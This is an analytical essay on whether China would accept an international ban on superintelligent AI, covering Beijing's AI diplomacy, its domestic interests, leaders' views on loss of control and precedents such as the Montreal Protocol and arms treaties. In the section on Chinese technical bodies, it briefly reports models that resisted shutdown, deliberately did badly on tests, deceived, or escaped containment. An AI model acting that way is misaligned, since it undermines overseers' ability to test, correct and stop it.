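Beijing wants a large part in writing the world's AI rules and has presented itself as the champion of countries that fear being left out. Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as an "international public good". The State Council says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and promises to help developing countries build their own capabilities.

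China has since founded an institution for this purpose, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, puts the later total at 38. No G7 country or EU member was among the first 29, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out.

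WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

The day after the signing, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", not one country's "solo performance" (DW's translation). According to a Chinese government (2026) account of the speech, he also warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries cannot share in AI.

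Open-weight models are the most practical part of China's offer to these countries, which can run them without depending on an American company. The State Council wants China to lead influential open-source projects, and it encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to them. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that Xi has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

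Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Sun argues that when computing power is scarce, it makes sense to give models away and compete on efficiency. Companies could change their minds if giving models away stopped paying, and Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan does not prevent laboratories such as Alibaba's from keeping their models closed.

A ban would leave existing open-weight models in use. If nobody could train better ones, Chinese models might remain among the best free models for decades, which would suit Beijing's diplomacy. But China could not keep releasing more powerful models, and under the MIRI draft it would have to help stop people abroad, including in countries to which it had promised open access, from improving the old ones beyond a fixed limit.

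A ban run by two powers would deepen the conflict. The MIRI draft would subject other countries to the same limits and inspections without promising them a seat on its executive council. Countries such as Indonesia or Pakistan could object that the two countries with the best AI were stopping others from catching up, and they could quote Xi's own speech in support.

At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an official from Iran, a member, called for fair, affordable access to AI models and computing power for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. He warned that technological restrictions could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. He probably meant American restrictions, but a ban could draw the same complaint.

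In November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning also urged countries not to form exclusive groups in AI development or governance, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*. Beijing usually aims this argument at American-led groups that exclude China, so it may apply it less strictly to a group that China helps to lead.

Some Chinese statements do leave room for China and the United States to lead. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should jointly discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing foreign-policy think tank, argued in May that only China and the United States could bring the world into an effective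 system of governance. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises that essay and another by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who says that global governance must include developing countries and cannot become a closed club. Cai also says that China would not accept compliance rules written by the United States alone.

These positions are compatible if the two governments negotiate first and other countries then get a real say in decisions. Such a ban would protect China's standing better than the MIRI draft, though involving more countries would make it harder to run. China would also gain prestige from negotiating as an equal of the United States, especially if it held a veto. Washington may be the larger obstacle to global rules. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, chaired by Xi, Trump said the United States opposed "any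 form of globalist regulation" of AI, The Daily Jagran reports.

### Who inside the system would gain or lose?

A ban would affect China's ministries, provinces and companies differently. The foreign ministry might gain most, because talks would make it central to the most important negotiation between the two countries, although it would then have to defend the result to WAICO's members. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, could gain new powers over training if Beijing extended its existing system of registration and review.

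Ministries responsible for growth have more to lose. China's planning commission (the National Development and Reform Commission) and energy regulator (the National Energy Administration) want globally leading centres for AI in energy, according to their *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, another official policy, translated by CSET, includes a goal of selecting 1,000 model enterprises. Neither goal obviously needs ASI, so the officials behind them could accept a narrow ban. Officials who have spent years building up the chip industry would find the MIRI draft much harder to accept.

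The commerce ministry also defends AI companies' sales abroad. In October it protested when the United States told civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI, as Mondo's *Kina se protivi američkim mjerama protiv kineskih kompanija u oblasti vještačke inteligencije* reports. The ministry sees American security rules as an excuse to hold Chinese companies back, and it may suspect the same of an American proposal to ban superintelligent AI.

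Provincial governments could lose from the rules on chips. Schaefer says that many built data centres to meet official targets, often with little regard for demand or electricity supply. The five-year plan already gives Beijing more control over where these centres go and provides for national monitoring of computing power. The MIRI draft would go further by moving even small clusters into declared facilities. Central planners might welcome some of that if they, rather than foreign inspectors, were in charge.

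The security services and the army could keep most of the AI they use now. They would also have the strongest reasons to object to foreigners examining their computers, and the army would suffer most if the United States cheated.

Among companies, the model developers have the most to lose. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. Zhipu and MiniMax, two other developers, have sold shares to the public, so a ban could also hurt their investors. Paul Triolo writes in the DigiChina collection that bank loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Only part of that went to AI, but lending on this scale gives many lenders an interest in the sector's growth. Alibaba would lose less than a company that only develops models, because it also sells cloud services and chips.

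These are estimates of what each group should want, and outsiders have few ways to check them. Ministries rarely argue in public, and official plans combine the wishes of many departments. Ben Murphy, who edits translations of Chinese policy documents, calls the five-year plan long on aspirations and short on specifics. Sun adds that companies often follow the government's priorities before anyone orders them to, so their public support is weak evidence of their private views. The views of the army and the security services are even harder to determine.

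Even a direct official statement can be ambiguous. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown in September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). This sounds like a rejection of the slowdown, but Guo may have been responding more to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security.

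Academics and advisers speak more freely, though AI Safety in China stresses that their views are not official policy. At a forum in Hong Kong, several rejected American executives' calls to slow down, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post. Gong Ke, who directs a state-backed AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI.

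Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told the same forum that "development is paramount". He added that any restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. That is far from accepting a ban, and nobody can yet reliably identify such systems in advance. But his position suggests that Chinese advisers who oppose a general slowdown might consider a ban only on AI that people could not control.

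## Do Chinese leaders believe that AI could escape human control?

Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders have said that AI must stay under human control, and a standards committee under the internet regulator has begun to describe how humans could lose that control. The leaders therefore accept loss of control as a policy issue, but it is unclear how likely they think it is. Whether China wants a ban, and what it would ask for in return, would depend largely on their estimate of that risk.

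Fearon's rule that a statement is more believable when the speaker has to give something up to make it applies here too. Beijing has mostly sent signals that require little sacrifice, such as speeches. Holding back a profitable Chinese model because it resisted shutdown would be more believable, since it would mean giving up revenue.

### What the leaders have said

Xi made his clearest statement about losing control of AI on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *China's Xi calls for 'secure, controllable' AI as competition with US grows* (Khaliq, 2026) reports that he had never attended the event before, although China has hosted it since 2018. Xi said that "we" must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control".

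Most of Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) is about growth and cooperation. The first of his four recommendations was to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" by spreading AI through every industry. The second was about risk, but he also used it to object to "overstretching the national security concept", which probably meant American export controls. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He did not mention superintelligence, explain how people might lose control, or suggest halting any AI development.

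His specific promises had little to do with control. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes, centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects encouraging statements by Chinese officials and scientists, quotes the line first. In the July edition, MIRI introduced it as a warning from Xi that AI could escape human control. MIRI rightly dropped that description from the October edition, because Xi may have had runaway AI in mind, but he could also have meant criminals or companies using AI in ways that the state cannot restrain.

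Two years earlier, at its third plenum in July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee had resolved to set up a system for overseeing AI safety. A plenum decision carries more weight inside China than a conference speech, because ministries have to act on it. But this commitment is a single clause in a very long document, beside items on network security and biosecurity. The clause uses the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", so it applies as easily to hacking and subversive content as to AI that escapes human control.

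Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, sounded more alarmed at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes him as one of the top seven officials in the country. Ding said that "reckless competition" between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, and that AI could turn out to be a Pandora's box. In the passages MIRI quotes, he attributes the danger to rivalry between countries and calls for "robust rules" agreed through the United Nations. That is close to the reasoning behind a ban, though Ding didn't say what the rules should forbid.

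Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, had been blunter in 2023, when he told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Three years later, Xi also compared AI to a horse, saying it should run fast as well as steadily.

The foreign ministry has since repeated Xi's language. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Asked about such warnings, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He neither endorsed nor disputed the researchers' estimates.

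The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has published a list of AI's dangers that points the other way. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, a Hong Kong news report, summarises his article for a Chinese official magazine. Chen put political security first, because hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict. His other five dangers were:

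- automated cyberattacks, for which he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber
- leaks of secrets through foreign AI products
- foreign monopolies and technology controls
- laws that lag behind the technology
- changes in warfare

The list, as HK01 reports it, does not include AI escaping human control. Chen was writing mainly for Chinese readers, so his priorities are probably a better guide to the security services' thinking than a speech to foreign guests.

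### What the technical bodies have written

The strongest official evidence of concern comes from TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI. It published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

Loss of control has become more prominent with each version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. In 2024, TC260 mentioned AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control only as an extreme scenario, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In 2025, it added a principle on preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect the long-term survival of humanity, China Daily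 reports. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also describes growing concern about losing control of AI.

The 2026 version is more specific. In the passage MIRI quotes, TC260 describes a "self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. TC260 says the possibility that this could outrun human control "demands attention and vigilance". It also lists deception and disobedience as risks, and discusses industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests, or escaped the environments meant to contain them.

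TC260 describes these dangers, which lead MIRI to want a ban, in a working document for Chinese regulators and companies. Some people inside the Chinese system clearly take them seriously. It is harder to judge how much those people influence Xi, because leaders don't necessarily share every concern in a technical document.

The framework also covers threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and pressure on carbon targets, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean analysis. One clause treats foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk inherent in AI. If an American negotiator proposed talks on "AI safety", the Chinese side could therefore cite its own published definition to put the chip restrictions on the agenda.

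The framework's new measures deal mainly with AI agents. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve its riskiest actions, and its operator should cancel its credentials when the agent is retired. OhmyNews compares this to managing staff. Such rules could help contain today's agents, but they would do little about an ASI that could outwit the people overseeing it. The framework is not a law, and national standards and industry rules are to put it into practice.

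In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT considered the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and preparation. It also tested 15 Chinese coding models for a more immediate danger and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

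We can't tell from CAICT's "unlikely" whether China should want a ban, because CAICT gave no percentage. In the worked example, racing stops being worthwhile even for an optimistic China once the danger passes about 1%, or about 5.7% if better AI would also bring each country benefits worth 50. CAICT's view may also have changed, since less than a year later TC260 was describing recursive self-improvement as a trend that AI had already shown.

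### A safety institute without inspectors

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at an event alongside an AI summit in Paris. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing organisations that mainly represents China abroad but can also advise the government.

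Unlike its British and American counterparts, CnAISDA did not appear to test advanced models itself when Singer and colleagues wrote, and there was no sign that it could require Chinese companies to submit to tests. Several of its members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, run their own tests. The association's leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship to the government is unclear. Its address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua University. One member, a centre for industrial development with little connection to AI, may be there to argue for economic growth.

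Singer and colleagues think that many of the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably backs the association mainly to secure a place in international discussions. They proposed watching the July 2025 Shanghai conference to see whether top leaders took advanced AI safety seriously and made concrete commitments.

The results were mixed. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, CnAISDA hosted its first plenary session on safety, and China published an action plan with detailed safety proposals. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event found it unclear how anyone would carry out the plan. Xi's appearance in 2026 also suggested that top leaders were paying attention, but his new commitments were to help other countries use AI.

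### The scientists who warn of extinction

Some of China's most respected AI scientists speak about the danger of AI much more plainly than the country's leaders do. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, warned in 2025 of "existential risks" from AI and said, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people."

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. He later said that a superintelligence might see people "as humans see ants". In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

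Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, was on the same panel. He complained that regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. MIRI groups him with Yao and Zeng as someone worried about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but the remark it quotes is about poor coordination.

Yao and other Chinese scientists have also taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings with Western researchers that began in 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They signed as individuals, so the statement committed neither government.

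These scientists matter because academics in China often carry new policy ideas to senior officials. CnAISDA's leaders include Yao, Zeng, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Singer and colleagues suggest that the group may already be influencing Xi. But China's leaders also hear from developers. DeepSeek's chief executive met both Xi and Li within weeks of the company's release of its R1 model in January 2025, and several government advisers have since rejected a slowdown.

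Chinese experts do discuss superintelligence, whatever assumptions underlie official strategy, and interest in the subject extends well beyond a few famous people. Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to Concordia AI figures reported in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Fudan University academics also published a report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026).

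### What Beijing has required of its own companies

China regulates AI heavily, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes regulators who still focus mainly on whether AI produces politically sensitive or otherwise forbidden content and pay less attention to systems that might escape human control. The leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Some people the Asia Society spoke to said that American chip restrictions leave these laboratories with less computing power for safety tests.

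A general AI law would be a stronger sign of commitment. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans have been vaguer, and Concordia AI concludes that the government does not consider it urgent. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants further legislation to include a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of especially dangerous AI. He admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a general law is needed.

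Enforcement is hard to see from outside. CAICT has found high risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT keeps most of the results anonymous, which protects the companies but leaves the public unable to tell which models are risky. When TC260 released its new framework, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quoted Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the Cyberspace Administration's technical centres, as saying that regular professional testing of safety guardrails still urgently needed work. Another expert quoted in the article praised regulatory "sandboxes" for giving developers room to make and correct mistakes.

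Beijing's spending on keeping AI controllable would be a useful test of what its leaders believe, but there appear to be no public figures. There is also no known case of regulators blocking a Chinese model because people might lose control of it.

Concordia AI reported in early 2025 that seventeen Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments. But Thorbecke writes that, by Concordia AI's count, only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. A government worried about loss of control could easily require such reports without slowing its companies down much.

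Weak safety practice is also found outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. The heads of American laboratories have warned of catastrophe for years while building more powerful models. If that does not prove they are insincere, weak safety practice in China does not prove that its leaders are insincere either.

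### How sceptics read the same evidence

MIRI wants a ban, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs. Its memo is useful as a collection of quotations, but it leaves out Chen's list of dangers and CAICT's low ranking. Most of the statements it quotes also had foreign audiences, including the World Economic Forum, the UN Security Council and Sanders's panel.

A sceptic could explain these statements as diplomacy. They require nothing of China, present it as a responsible power and support its case for a larger role in making global rules. Xi's speech fits this explanation well, because he combined his warning with an offer of help to poorer countries and a complaint about the misuse of national security. TC260's framework fits it less well. Xinhua presents the framework as carrying out Xi's global governance initiative, but detailed guidance on how to run AI agents would probably do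 little to impress foreigners.

Another explanation is that "control" means control by the Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that parts of its idea of safety would look unsafe in freer societies. Chen's article and the regulators' attention to content support this reading. But Thorbecke reports that Concordia AI finds official concern shifting from the content AI systems produce to what they can do. Political censorship also doesn't explain why TC260 would discuss models that resist shutdown.

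A sceptic could also argue that Chinese leaders don't expect superintelligence soon. This fits CAICT's ranking and the emphasis on applications in China's economic plans. Leaders could hold this view and still sincerely worry about AI agents escaping their operators, since such agents need not be superintelligent to do serious damage. This argument may be the most plausible of the three, because it explains why technical officials discuss loss of control while the government still requires so little of its companies.

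Future events could help to separate these explanations:

| If Beijing were to... | It would suggest that... |
|---|---|
| delay a leading Chinese model because it deceived testers or resisted shutdown | leaders fear loss of control enough to pay for safety |
| require tests for self-improvement and publish the results by company | concern has spread from experts to regulators |
| raise loss of control abroad but leave it out of domestic rules and budgets | the warnings are mainly diplomacy |
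| punish developers only over forbidden content | "control" mainly means political control |
| fund defences against rogue agents but plan nothing for ASI | leaders fear accidents but do not expect superintelligence |

Chinese leaders' private estimates of the risk would be better evidence than any of these, but Beijing may have reason to hide them. The most convincing signs that leaders believe AI could escape human control would probably be domestic decisions that hurt a favoured company and that Beijing did not advertise abroad.

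### Why support for governance is not support for a ban

Chinese leaders could sincerely believe that AI might escape human control and still continue developing it, because they could also believe that good regulation would prevent an escape. Governments respond to the risk of plane crashes with inspections and licences, and Xi's remedies for AI are similar: laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Many supporters of a ban doubt that regulation could contain ASI, but no senior Chinese leader has publicly expressed that doubt.

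China could also want a ban without fearing that AI could escape human control, since a halt would protect it from an American ASI. Evidence about whether its leaders have this fear therefore only partly indicates what Beijing would sign.

The Chinese proposals closest to a ban would stop AI work only in an emergency. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report co-led by Zeng Yi, calls for international procedures to suspend risky experiments and halt the use of models once a catastrophic danger is identified. The Cyberspace Administration organises the conference, but official accounts of the main sessions show its leaders barely mentioning AI, according to Concordia AI. Zhou's safety valve would also be temporary and subject to strict conditions.

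The MIRI draft would instead stop development before anyone had seen the dangerous system, and the halt could last for decades. MIRI's memo cites only one Chinese signatory, Zeng, to a call to pause the training of larger models. The letter he signed in 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months.

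## What has brought China into binding agreements before?

China has accepted binding limits on its industries and weapons before, usually after other governments offered it money, access to their markets or a privileged position. It has refused to limit its nuclear arsenal while that arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. A ban on ASI would also require China to stop while it is behind, so its refusals are at least as relevant as its agreements.

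### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans used these chemicals. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and provided for trade sanctions.

China still refused to sign. Beijing wanted rich countries to pay the full cost of replacing the chemicals, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). China had twelve CFC factories by 1989 and fast-growing demand, so its refusal seriously threatened the treaty. Even if China, India, Indonesia and Brazil had joined and complied, their added consumption during the ten-year delay could have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level.

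Beijing accepted the science on ozone loss but refused the treaty because it put modernization first. A spokesman for China's environment agency said the Chinese would suffer most from ozone loss because they made up a fifth of humanity, but that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would go on making the chemicals.

In 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed an international fund to pay for the switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments agreed to one in London in June 1990 and promised to transfer the best available substitutes to developing countries. The fund opened on 1 January 1991, according to the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. China joined the Montreal Protocol and its London Amendment together on 14 June 1991, UNEP records.

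Zhao (2002), in *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, finds that access to the fund was a major reason for China's decision to join the protocol. China also had other motives. Its exporters could have lost foreign customers if they kept using CFCs, its scientists had been pressing the issue since at least 1986, and the negotiations gave Beijing a chance to lead the developing countries.

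Pfluger compares China with India, which also joined the treaty, even though its scientists, businesses and environment ministry mostly didn't want it and its government saw no prestige in it. The payments and the threat of trade sanctions were enough to persuade India, so they were probably the most important motives for China as well.

China kept its early promises. It froze its consumption and production of CFCs by 1999 and of halons, used in fire extinguishers, by 2002. Zhao credits the fund's switch from financing individual projects to financing whole industries in exchange for industry-wide cuts. Under the earlier approach, one factory could expand while another converted. Zhao also recommends making further payments depend on proof of compliance.

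China's later compliance was less consistent. In 2018, scientists monitoring the atmosphere reported rising emissions of CFC-11, years after every country had officially stopped making it. Further measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Beijing acted against illegal producers. Outsiders discovered the cheating because they could measure the gas in the air far from its source, but a secret training run would leave nothing comparable in the air to measure.

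### From a US–China understanding to a world treaty

Companies replaced many of the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In June 2013, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together to reduce HFCs. In 2016, the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which set binding reduction schedules for every member.

China again got easier terms under the Kigali Amendment. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group that opposed the amendment, complains in *Forcing the UNs Hand on China* (2024) that China counts as a developing country, gets an extra decade to comply and can draw on the fund. The sums are modest. IGSD's *The Kigali Amendment's and China's* (2018) reports that governments gave the fund $540 million for 2018 to 2020, shared among all developing countries. Donor countries and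 philanthropists offered another $80 million for early work on HFCs.

China accepted the Kigali Amendment on 17 June 2021, binding itself before the United States did. The Competitive Enterprise Institute was still urging the US Senate to reject the amendment in 2022.

Supporters of an ASI ban also want the two largest powers to agree first. That worked for HFCs, but China took eight years to accept the deal after the two leaders reached an understanding, and the treaty, fund and secretariat already existed.

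### Nuclear status and the test ban

In 1992, China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it had long denounced as unfair. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, so it could keep its arsenal, while nearly every other member promised never to build nuclear weapons. In return, China had to help stop nuclear weapons from spreading and negotiate towards disarmament, for which the treaty sets no deadline.

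China received no money for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but the treaty confirmed its position as one of five recognised nuclear powers and required it to give up very little. The government white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) says that China has fulfilled its obligations. Critics could point to its growing arsenal, though the NPT doesn't limit how many weapons the five may have.

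The test-ban treaty of 1996 went further by forbidding all nuclear explosions, which makes it hard to develop new types of warhead. China signed even though, by its own account, it had carried out the fewest tests of the five nuclear powers. This is the closest China has come to what an ASI ban would require, because it accepted a halt to further development while its rivals had far more experience.

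But China carried out its last declared test in July 1996, only two months before it signed the treaty. It has never ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States. USAfrica's *China rejects U.S. push to join nuclear talks with Russia* (2025) lists both among the countries whose absence keeps the treaty from entering into force. Governments negotiating an ASI ban could likewise face a rush to finish large training runs before the deadline, then years in which each waits for the other to ratify.

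### Joining the world trading system

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, after fifteen years of negotiations. It cut tariffs, opened protected markets and agreed to let international panels judge trade complaints against it. In return, its exporters got more secure access to other members' markets. Chinese reformers also wanted many of the changes for their own reasons.

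American governments have complained ever since about China's subsidies and its pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. But China has complied with some rulings against it. It buys more foreign corn and wheat partly because it began to obey a 2019 ruling on its import quotas, according to *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (Bown, 2022).

A WTO panel can rule against China without China's consent, and the country that wins the case can eventually retaliate with tariffs. The MIRI draft has no equivalent because it gives the United States and China vetoes. The veto could help persuade China to join, but it would also make a ruling against China harder to obtain.

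### The promise to stop stealing trade secrets

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of companies for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage and provided for no inspectors to check compliance. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and shortly before Xi's visit American newspapers reported that Washington was preparing sanctions.

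The best public evidence of what happened next is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 successful break-ins over nearly three and a half years, 182 of them at American organisations. The number of intrusions under way fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

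The agreement cannot explain most of this fall, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two leaders met. FireEye attributes it to Xi's reorganisation of the army, his campaign against officials who used state resources for private ends, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure. Intrusions dropped further just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

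Some Obama officials gave more credit to American pressure. In MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, pointed to the 2014 charges. The timing fits his account and Xi's reforms equally well.

The measurements are also limited because FireEye saw mainly what happened to its own clients, which a critic quoted by The Christian Science Monitor called a small sample. More skilled hackers could also have gone unnoticed. FireEye thought the remaining attacks were more focused and still successful, and it saw 13 groups break into corporate networks after the agreement.

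In June 2016, American security executives and government advisers still thought China appeared to be keeping its word, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). By late 2018, after relations had worsened, American officials were publicly accusing Beijing of breaking the promise. At best, the agreement helped for about three years to curb something Xi already had his own reasons to restrain.

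### The promise to buy American goods

The trade deal that Donald Trump signed in January 2020 contained unusually precise promises. China would buy $502.4 billion of American goods and services over two years, $200 billion more than if it had kept buying at the 2017 rate. Bown calculates that it bought $288.8 billion, 57% of the target and $13.6 billion less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate.

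| Category | Share of the target met |
|---|---|
| Farm products | 83% |
| Manufactured goods | 59% |
| Aircraft, engines and parts | 18% |
| Services | 52% |
| Energy | 37% |

Some of the shortfall had causes other than bad faith. The pandemic cut business travel and tourism by 90%, regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, and the American energy industry had warned the Trump administration that it couldn't produce enough to meet the target. Bown blames both governments for agreeing to an unrealistic target. He thinks some other parts of the deal were worth keeping, including China's promises to remove technical barriers to American farm exports and to open its financial sector.

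China could keep those promises by changing its own rules, whereas the purchases also depended on prices, shipping and what American companies had to sell. In that respect, a limit on training would be easier to keep than a purchase target, because a government can order its companies to obey it whatever happens to the economy. The purchase deal also set a higher target for the second year than for the first, so much of what China had promised was still due when the first shortfall appeared.

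### The nuclear limits China refuses

Since 2019, Trump has wanted China to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, but Beijing has consistently declined to negotiate limits. In August 2025, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the idea "neither reasonable nor realistic", according to TRT Global's *Beijing rejects Trump's call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*. He said the American and Chinese arsenals were "not at the same level at all".

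Estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute support him on the numbers. In 2024, the United States had 3,708 warheads and Russia 4,380, not counting retired ones, while China had about 500. China has since passed 600. The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* reports that the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. If it does, and the American total stays the same, the United States would go from having more than seven times as many warheads as China in 2024 to less than four times as many.

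China's white paper says the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm. It supports gradual reductions towards a lower balance and says China will keep its own forces at the minimum its security requires. Beijing proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first, rather than limit how many they have.

The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* treats the "special and primary" formula as a long-standing excuse for avoiding serious talks. Security Outlines' *Moralising Arms Control Vocabulary* adds that it lets China present its refusal as a matter of principle. Both criticisms may be fair, but the formula also reflects a real problem, because a treaty that froze all three arsenals today would preserve an American advantage that China is spending heavily to reduce.

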